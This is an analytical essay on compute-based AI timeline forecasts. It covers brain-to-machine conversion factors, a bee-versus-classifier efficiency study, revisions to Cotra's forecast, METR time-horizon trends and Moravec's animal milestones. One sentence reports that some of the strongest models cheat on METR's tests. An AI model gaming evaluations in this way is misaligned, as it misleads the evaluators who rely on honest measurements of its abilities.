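Cotra assumed that a machine needs about ten FLOP for every FLOP that a brain performs. Yudkowsky thought nobody could know such a conversion factor before AGI existed. Their argument is harder to follow because "conversion factor" can refer either to the compute needed to emulate a piece of nervous tissue by reproducing what its cells do, or to the compute needed to match what the tissue achieves, by any method.

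A brain can use far more computation than a computer to do the same arithmetic. Eleni Shor, who posted on LessWrong as guicost, points out that adding two six-digit numbers occupies a good part of a human brain for a couple of seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, that is more than a quadrillion operations for a sum that a computer can do in one.

### The price of imitating a neuron

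The compute needed for emulation depends on how much of each cell the modeller includes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple point neuron, takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which also models the channels that carry ions through the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing it into five compartments, so that its branches can have different voltages, multiplies the compute by roughly five.

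Simulating synapses takes additional compute, often more than simulating the neurons. Most simulations update every synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives can reduce the total compute by a couple of orders of magnitude. Memory is a problem too. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest neurons would need 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data.

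None of these figures includes neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or the lasting synaptic changes that store memories. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP per second for a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the requirement radically uncertain.

Another way to estimate how much compute equals a neuron is to train an artificial network to imitate one. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a large branching neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They sent varied patterns of input to its synapses and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would spike. A network with one hidden unit could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, but the pyramidal cell required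 seven layers with 128 channels each. The 2021 journal version gives a range of five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond differently depending on the voltage around them, and one hidden layer was enough when those receptors were removed.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the team's own research centre in Jerusalem, says that simulating one cortical neuron took about 600 to 900 artificial ones. That ratio does not justify multiplying estimates of the brain's computing power by the same factor. The network was imitating a simulation, not a living cell, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster than that simulation, so it reproduced the cell's output with much less computation.

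The size of the network also depends as much on its design as on the neuron it imitates. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original design was already close to its best performance with four layers. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built a model with internal memories that fade slowly, as some quantities in a real cell do. It needed 53,000 parameters to reach the same standard of spike prediction as the original network, which had 9.2 million. A version that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only 8,000.

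The table multiplies these per-neuron compute figures by the human brain's 86 billion neurons. For the trained networks, it assumes one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond. The first three rows leave out synapses.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP per second for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
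| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | about 300 to 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | about 1,500 to 5,000 | 10<sup>17</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Deep network, 9.2 million parameters | 18 million | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Leaky-memory model, 53,000 parameters | 106,000 | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Leaky-memory model with branches, 8,000 parameters | 16,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |

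The last three rows describe the same simulated cell. The compute needed to simulate it fell more than a thousandfold in three years because researchers found a better way to imitate it, although they had learned nothing new about the neuron itself. In 2020 the result seemed to support Dettmers's figure of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second for a human brain, but by 2023 it no longer did. This supports Yudkowsky's position, because a conversion factor measured today partly reflects how much engineers currently know. Such measurements are better treated as upper limits, since somebody may find an imitation that needs less compute.

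A machine that only has to match a brain's abilities may not need to imitate individual neurons. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes a trade-off between the number of neurons in an artificial network and the complexity of each one. The trade-off appears whether the fixed budget is parameters, FLOP or training time. Designers can therefore choose between many simple neurons and fewer complex ones, and they have no particular reason to copy the brain's balance.

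### Bees against an image classifier

Cotra supported her conversion factor partly by claiming that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute. Shor investigated that claim as an intern at Open Philanthropy and published the results in 2021. The investigation focused on few-shot image classification, which means learning a category from very few labelled examples. For example, someone who has seen one picture each of a cat, a lamb and a pig might have to label a new picture of a cat. This is a rough test of how efficiently a system learns new tasks, an ability that Cotra expected a transformative model to need.

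The data on bees came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample image on the first wall. It then flew through a hole into a second chamber, where it could see four images on the far wall of a third chamber. Each image had a tube beside it, and the tube next to the matching image led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its answer. They kept moving the correct image so that bees couldn't memorise its position, and ran a control to check that the bees weren't following a smell.

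Training took three days, and each bee earned about 80 rewards for finding an exact copy of the sample. The researchers then tested whether the bees could, without further training, pick a different image from the same category as the sample. The categories were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent.

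Shor looked for a machine-learning model that had been tested on a similar problem. Given the layout of the maze, a bee would have seen each image at a resolution of only about 20 × 20 pixels. The closest standard test was CIFAR-FS, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels and come from 100 categories. Models must choose among five categories after seeing one example of each, which is slightly harder than choosing among four. A simple statistical model suggested that the bees' 60 per cent was equivalent to about 55 per cent with five choices. Published models scored between about 70 and 90 per cent, so Shor used the weakest, a 2019 model that scored 72.8 per cent.

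A 12-layer convolutional network performs most of that model's computation. Shor estimated that this network uses about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP per image, based on the known compute of a similar 18-layer network, adjusted for depth and image size. Counting the operations directly would probably have been more accurate.

The estimate for the bee followed Carlsmith's method and borrowed his figures for human neurons:

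1. A bee's brain has about a billion synapses. At 0.3 signals per second and 10 FLOP per signal, they account for 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per second.
2. It has about a million neurons. At 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second each to decide when to fire, they account for 10<sup>10</sup>.
3. The mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's learning, contain about a third of its neurons. A third of the total is about 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per second.
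4. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, one choice costs 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP.

The machine therefore used about a thousandth as much compute as the bee. The five-second figure was close to a guess, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report how long a choice took. They gave only enough detail to suggest that a visit to the maze lasted under 30 seconds.

Shor concluded that the evidence broadly supports the biological anchors framework, because neither the machine nor the bees were clearly better. The machine needed less compute, but the bees learned from far fewer examples of the task. A 1,000-fold gap is also not much larger than the uncertainty in estimates of brain compute, which Carlsmith put at about two orders of magnitude. A much wider gap would have made extrapolation from animals look suspect. Shor had expected the bees to be more efficient, so the result was a reason to expect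 AI sooner. Using it in Cotra's model moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2035, though Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

The bee study is fairly weak support for the framework. Cotra's central guess was that a machine needs ten times as much compute as a brain, while the bee study suggests it needs a thousandth as much, a difference of a factor of 10,000. If a result that far from the guess counts in favour of the framework, many other results would too.

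### Why the bee's bill may be too high

The most important objection is that a bee uses the same brain for many other tasks. Its visual system also detects movement and judges distance, while the image classifier only classifies images. Shor agreed that this was probably the largest bias in the comparison and didn't know how to correct for it. One commenter argued that if classification were the only skill bees needed to survive, they would probably have evolved to do it with far fewer neurons.

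Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who also commented, said that bees may not try very hard. A bee might recognise the right image 90 per cent of the time but go to it only 60 per cent of the time because it sometimes wants to do something else. The experiment gives this idea some support. The bees scored about 60 per cent even when they only had to find an exact copy of an image they had trained on, and did no worse when they had to match by category, so something other than the difficulty of categorising was holding them back. Shor blamed the small apparent size of the images, but poor motivation would also fit the results.

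Shah made what he called a wild guess that these biases accounted for a factor of about 50. A transformative model would then need about 20 times less compute than a human brain, rather than 1,000 times less, and the median date would be around 2045.

The choice of task is also a problem. Shor admitted to choosing it mainly because scientists had studied it in both bees and machines, and acknowledged that the theoretical case for it was not very strong. That is a reasonable way to get a first number, but it favours machines, because engineers build benchmarks for tasks they are making progress on. No machine in 2021 could forage in a meadow for a day, so bees and machines could not be compared on that task.

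Some considerations favour the model over the bee. One commenter said that engineers can reduce the compute such networks use at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, for example by storing numbers less precisely. Another commenter complained that the comparison counts only the compute used to run the model, when most of the compute goes into training it. Whether that is unfair to the bee depends on what counts as the bee's training. The training took very little compute if it was just three days in a maze, but far more than the model's if it includes the evolution of the bee's brain.

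These doubts could change the result substantially. In Carlsmith's ranges, each neuron's firing decisions could take anything from 100 to a million FLOP per second, and the figures for synapses are also uncertain. With the lowest values throughout, the machine's advantage falls from a factor of 1,000 to about 17. With the highest, it rises to about 90,000. Carlsmith also considered that people might use between 0.3 and 10 per cent of their visual cortex to classify images. If bees use the same share of their mushroom bodies for their task, the central estimate of the advantage falls to between 3 and 100. With the lowest values and the 0.3 per cent share, the machine needs about 20 times as much compute as the bee.

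### Thirty-six neurons for a face

More recent work suggests that the lower estimates of how much compute a bee uses are worth taking seriously. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) simulated the path from a bee's eye to its mushroom bodies. The model's 5,625 light sensors feed 625 neurons, which feed another 250. Those feed just 50 neurons in the lobula, a later stage of visual processing. The lobula neurons learned to detect moving edges at particular angles from exposure to pictures of flowers and natural scenes, without any reward.

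The team then trained the model to tell patterns apart and tested it with fewer lobula neurons. With 36 it could still tell one human face from another, as real honeybees can, but with 16 it could tell apart only some simpler patterns. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, calls the numbers "staggeringly small" in the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*.

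But the 36 neurons are only one layer. Hundreds of others process their input, and learning happens in the mushroom bodies. The model also failed a test that real bees pass, recognising how bars at different angles are arranged across the four quarters of a pattern. So the result shows that a small circuit is enough for some hard discriminations, but not how many neurons a living bee uses for them.

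A finding that insects see well with few neurons suggests that matching a brain takes little compute in absolute terms, but it also affects the conversion factor by making the machine's advantage over the bee look smaller. If a bee needs only 1 per cent of its mushroom bodies to classify an image, one choice should count as 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP, and the machine is ahead by a factor of 10, not 1,000.

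The model's success also depended on movement. It told a plus sign from a multiplication sign at least 96 per cent of the time when it scanned the lower half of the pattern at a bee's normal speed, but only 60 per cent when it stayed still. By moving, a bee gets information that a larger network might otherwise have to extract from a single image. Part of the brain's apparent computational efficiency may therefore come from the body's movement, which synapse counts leave out.

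### What a factor of 1,000 does to the date

Cotra's calculation used 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second for a transformative model. If this brain-based figure is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the rest of the simplified medium-horizon example stays the same, training compute changes about a millionfold, because it grows roughly with the square of the model's size.

| Size of the model (FLOP per second) | Training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Year it becomes affordable |
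|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | about 2028 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | about 2044 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>40</sup> | after 2100 |

In the first row, better algorithms reduce the requirement to about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by 2028, when the largest training budget of $2.8 billion buys slightly more than that. In the last row, better algorithms have cut the requirement by their maximum factor of 1,000 by 2040, but it is still 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP, about a million times what anyone can afford in 2044. If chips kept getting cheaper at the same pace, the requirement would become affordable in about 2089. The model assumes that this trend also reaches a limit, which pushes the date past 2100.

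An upward error delays the date far more than a downward one advances it, because two of the three trends have slowed by the 2040s. The median of Cotra's full model moves less, since the evolution anchor doesn't depend on the model's size.

Both outer rows have some evidence behind them. The web edition of the brain emulation survey gives 10<sup>19</sup> for simulating a human brain neuron by neuron. Applying the bee study's ratio to Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> gives 10<sup>12</sup>, which is even lower than the first row. A forecaster who uses the compute needed for emulation as the conversion factor will therefore expect AI after 2100, while one who takes the bee result at face value will expect it this decade. For a forecast about learned systems, the relevant figure is the compute needed to match what a brain can do, and the compute needed to emulate the brain is at most an upper bound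 on it. Evidence that worm neurons are complicated raises only this upper bound, unless the complexity does something useful that a machine can't do more simply.

### Comparisons that would narrow the range

The bee study is decent evidence that machines don't need thousands of times more compute than a nervous system to recognise images, since even the least favourable assumptions above give a lower ratio. We can't infer the ratio for a human brain from it, because it covers one task in one insect and nobody knows whether the ratio stays the same as brains get larger or tasks get broader.

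Several further comparisons would help:

- **Many tasks with one machine.** A single system would have to do most of what a bee does with its eyes, which would deal with the objection about shared use. One of Shor's commenters suggested going further and asking how much of a bee's behaviour a drone could reproduce with existing algorithms.
- **Tasks that biologists choose.** If they picked the tasks before anyone knew how well machines did, convenience would no longer favour the machines.
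- **Animals of different sizes.** The same test on a fly, a bee and a mouse would show whether the ratio drifts as brains grow. A forecast about people depends on that drift more than on the value for any one animal.
- **Measurements in place of guesses.** Researchers could time the bees' choices, record how often their neurons fire, and silence parts of the brain to find out which ones the task requires.
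- **Learning as well as running.** Shor thought that a bee learning in a maze resembles a language model picking up a task from its prompt more than it resembles a network in training, and suggested testing general-purpose models on that basis.

The measurements are probably the easiest place to start. The five-second guess alone could be wrong by a factor of ten, and filming the maze would settle it.

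## How compute-based forecasts have fared since 2020

People can now check Cotra's forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and her assumption that larger training runs would keep producing more capable machines. Her date for transformative AI remains untested because it hasn't arrived, but few forecasters still expect to wait until the 2050s. Most of those who changed their minds did so because AI progressed faster than she forecast, not because of new findings about brains.

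### The error in the growth rate

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company triples its training compute and new algorithms make each operation twice as useful, its effective compute grows sixfold.

In 2025, John Crox graded a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, comparing forecasts of this growth with Epoch AI's data. Davidson had extended Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Alexander writes in his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

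Physical compute explains only a small part of the gap. The number of FLOP used in the largest training runs multiplied by about 3.6 each year, coincidentally the same growth rate that was forecast for effective compute. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, so they roughly predicted the boom in data centres, but they didn't allow for companies making each training run longer. Their big error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew by 200 per cent a year when they had forecast 30 per cent.

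### Why image recognition was a poor guide

Cotra relied on Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, which used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, the best method could match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times fewer FLOP, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this rate to about 1.3. Epoch AI's figure for recent AI is 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of her error came from lowering the rate and the rest from relying on image recognition.

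Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to do it with less compute. There was far more room for improvement on the hardest tasks AI could do.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how some algorithms barely help in small training runs but help a lot in large ones. This effect may also have contributed, though he doesn't apply it to Cotra's forecast. In his made-up example, a method cuts the compute needed by about 10 per cent at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A study of how little compute it takes to match a 2012 network looks only at small runs, so it would miss most of that benefit.

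Cotra's other evidence wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Christiano thought an older review of six fields was consistent with the required computation halving every 13 to 36 months, which is much slower than the seven and a half months implied by threefold progress a year. Cotra did warn that there was "massive room for judgment" in her figure and that many readers would want to change it.

But her model used a single rate of algorithmic progress rather than a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster, though he had two more years of data than she did. Because the rate was fixed, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

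### Correcting the date

A short calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. The largest training run in 2020 used roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>. Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>. At 3.6-fold a year this takes

log(3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) / log(3.6) ≈ 20.6 years,

and at 10.7-fold it takes about 11.2 years. The table also corrects hardware and algorithms separately. It assumes that the forecast for physical compute was 3.6 / 1.3, or about 2.8-fold a year.

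| | Physical compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | about 2041 |
| Correcting physical compute only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | about 2037 |
| Correcting algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | about 2032 |
| Correcting both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | about 2031 |

The first date is close to 2044, the result of the fuller version of this calculation. Correcting only the algorithms removes most of the error.

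These dates assume that growth continues at the same rate. Cotra thought better algorithms could reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most, and if they improved threefold a year, they would have reached that limit in 2026. If algorithms stopped improving now, hardware growing 3.6-fold a year would reach the anchor in about 2035. So far there is no sign that algorithmic progress is slowing.

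Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but that date also depends on a second change Crox made. The new growth rates alone moved the date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training compute required from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, because he estimated that AI systems from 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. With both changes, his average date was about 2030.

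The corrected model's date of 2030 now sounds reasonable to many forecasters, but this doesn't prove the model right, because the forecasters could be wrong too.

### Training runs in 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there added that the largest models could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

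Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that much of the recent progress came from algorithms, so compute is a less accurate guide to the frontier than people expected. If outsiders overestimated compute, they probably underestimated algorithmic progress, because the models reached the same abilities with less compute than outsiders had assumed.

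To compare 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with Cotra's anchors, we have to convert it to the equivalent with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, each FLOP is worth 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, times as much, and the equivalent is about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup>. That exceeds her lifetime anchor of 10<sup>28</sup>, but is about 140 times too small for the short-horizon anchor and 400,000 times too small for the medium-horizon one. The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, the equivalent is only 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold annual improvement, which would make it 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, half of what the short-horizon anchor requires.

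METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours and Opus 4.5 about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The commenter on backslashN's post guessed that both were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

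In November 2026, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did better on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

These abilities don't amount to transformative AI in Cotra's sense, because they haven't changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Assuming threefold progress a year, effective compute has passed her lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI. This is weak evidence against that anchor, which she already considered unlikely.

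Alexander argues that current AI also rules out the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because models can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. But Cotra's horizon length is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, not the length of task the trained model can do. A model trained to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately and may still complete a task that takes a person hours. By Epoch AI's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, no training run has reached the short-horizon anchor, so it remains untested.

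### How each side did

Companies trained much larger models, and the models kept getting better, as Cotra's supporters had expected. Many people had found this part of her forecast the hardest to believe. Most people who use such models now think her date is about twenty years too late, mainly because of the input she had studied least.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. He argued that AI would arrive sooner either because deep learning worked quickly or because researchers invented something better, and so far deep learning has been enough. Alexander took him to be predicting a new paradigm, which had not appeared by early 2026. Alexander counts only one major change of pace since Cotra's forecast, in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as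 fast since April 2024. Alexander regards reasoning models as an important improvement to the existing approach, not a replacement for it.

Yudkowsky was also right when he complained in 2021 that Cotra's allowance for better algorithms was far too small. But a steady percentage rate, higher than Cotra's, has so far described the arrival of new methods fairly well, which he thought no steady rate could do.

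The blogger nostalgebraist had similarly mixed success. He said that Cotra's complicated model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue, but that assumption turned out not to be the main problem. He also pointed out, almost in passing, that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition.

### Did the biology do any work?

Alexander notes that Cotra's result barely changes if you keep only the anchor based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter even less, as shown in the table, which extends both growth rates from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 without any limits.

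| Anchor | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2052 | 2037 |

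At the faster rate, a compute requirement ten trillion times higher delays AI by only about 12 years, so a mistake about how much a worm's neurons compute would hardly change the forecast.

However, compute trends alone would not have produced a date for AGI. They show how fast effective compute is growing, but a forecaster also needs to know how much AGI requires. In 2020, AI could do so little useful work that its abilities gave few clues about this. Brains and evolution at least suggested a range. Without them, someone could have argued equally well that AGI needed ten times GPT-3's compute or 10<sup>50</sup> FLOP.

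Biology contributed much less to choosing an estimate within that range. The midpoint between the lifetime and evolution anchors on a logarithmic scale is about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, the same as the medium-horizon anchor that Cotra considered most likely. A forecaster who took that midpoint would have done as well as one who worked through the formula for training a brain-sized network.

Earlier forecasts also show that an estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't determine the forecast date for AGI. In about 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the brain's operations per second to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Moravec used the same kind of estimate at about the same time to predict it for 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

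By 2025, Crox had estimated the compute requirement another way, from the share of research AI could already do, which he put at 2.5 per cent. His requirement was 5,000 times smaller than the one in Davidson's model, which came mostly from Cotra's anchors. This change alone moved the forecast date from 2040 to 2032, a larger shift than the new growth rates caused. The 2.5 per cent estimate is very uncertain, but people can improve it by observing AI systems at work, without studying the brain.

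### What forecasters use now

Many forecasts now extend trends in AI itself. Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends trends in compute, investment and benchmark scores. The best-known trend is probably METR's time horizon, which for years doubled about every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, it has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months.

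Suppose the time horizon was 12 hours in early 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. AI would reach that horizon in spring 2027 at the faster rate and in mid-2028 at the older rate. It would reach a year of work, about 2,000 hours, in spring 2028 or mid-2030.

This method also has to assume an endpoint, because nobody knows how long a task AI must complete before it transforms the economy. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI could start seriously improving itself once its horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. He warns that the horizon on METR's chart might be quite different.

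The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long people took to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

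It is less clear how well the tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every three and a half months, a 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about a year and a half. But Naam found that the gap was growing, which would lengthen the delay. As with Cotra's model, an error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the starting point.

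The supply of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models may also be running out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Metavert says that some of the strongest models exceed the range of METR's tests or cheat on them.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

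The forecasts with the shortest timelines rely on evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Cotra, who now works at METR, argues that it has in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She draws on a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators thought automation by AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued, but the public version of their findings leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative.

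Cotra then estimates how much more work researchers must be getting done:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
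3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up by now may need to be about tenfold.

If faster research produces better AI, and better AI speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra stresses that the estimate of ten is very uncertain.

Others doubt that AI is the cause. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents weren't good enough to explain the speedup. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. If so, its progress won't necessarily keep accelerating.

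A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, so when it fixed the problem, the gains from two years of research arrived at once. That would explain the sudden improvement, but forecasters should not then expect it to continue at the same pace.

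### The current range of dates

The forecasts below are for different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher, for instance, could arrive well before AI transforms the economy.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median 2052 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | Median 2043 |
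| Crox | 2025 | Full economic automation | About 2030 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2026 | AGI | Median about 2029 |
| djbinder's emulation memo | 2026 | AGI | Within 20 years, probably 5 to 10 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the most aggressive forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows its development. They moved their dates earlier largely because of METR's findings about Anthropic, so nostalgebraist's objection applies to them too. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now think it has.

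In February 2026, Alexander wrote that serious views ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The later dates came mainly from people who expect current methods to stop working. METR's results on judgment give some support to these later dates. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, and much of the economy's work can't be checked that way. Most of the people in the table belong to a fairly small community that has long taken early AGI seriously, so the table doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe.

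### What would show that brain-based figures help?

The arrival of transformative AI would only weakly test these forecasts. Cotra's anchors cover 13 orders of magnitude, so a requirement picked at random from that range, on a logarithmic scale, would fall within a factor of ten of the medium-horizon anchor about 15 per cent of the time. Even if that anchor turned out to be right, luck would be a reasonable explanation.

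A better test would use many separate abilities. Neuroscientists can estimate roughly how much of the brain people use for recognising objects, understanding speech or controlling their hands. Forecasters could choose abilities that AI hasn't yet matched and use these estimates to predict how much effective compute AI will need for each. Other forecasters would make predictions from AI trends alone. If the brain-based predictions were more accurate, even after allowing for differences in money and training data, this would show that brain estimates add useful information to the trends.

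## Do animals mark stages of AI capability?

Forecasters can also compare machines with whole animals. If AI has to reach the levels of an insect, a mouse and a monkey before it reaches the human level, knowing which animal today's machines match would show how much progress remains. These milestones are useful only if people can agree on when a machine has reached one and machines tend to reach them in a known order.

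### Moravec's four generations

Along with his estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each paired with an animal (*Robots, After All*, 2003). He measured the robots' computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Generation | Animal | MIPS | Expected by about | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 10,000 | 2020 | Almost any simple chore that someone has programmed |
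| Second | Mouse | 300,000 | 2033 | Improve through rewards and penalties |
| Third | Monkey | 10 million | 2043 | Learn by rehearsing tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | Human | 300 million | 2053 | Reason abstractly and generalise |

Moravec thought the computers of 2003 matched an insect or a very small fish. A year later, he said his new company, Seegrid, was building self-navigating vehicles at the level of a guppy.

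He expected the later stages for two reasons: his estimate of the brain's computing power, scaled up from the retina, and the time evolution had taken. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's about 200 million years after that. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, ten million times as fast. If evolutionary time is a rough measure of engineering difficulty, robots should need about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution. That gives a date of 2038, fifteen years earlier than the one in the table.

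The animal names correspond only loosely to the numbers beside them. Moravec estimated that imitating a gram of nervous tissue takes about 50,000 MIPS. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams, so imitating it should take about 20,000 MIPS, but he gave his mouselike robot fifteen times as much.

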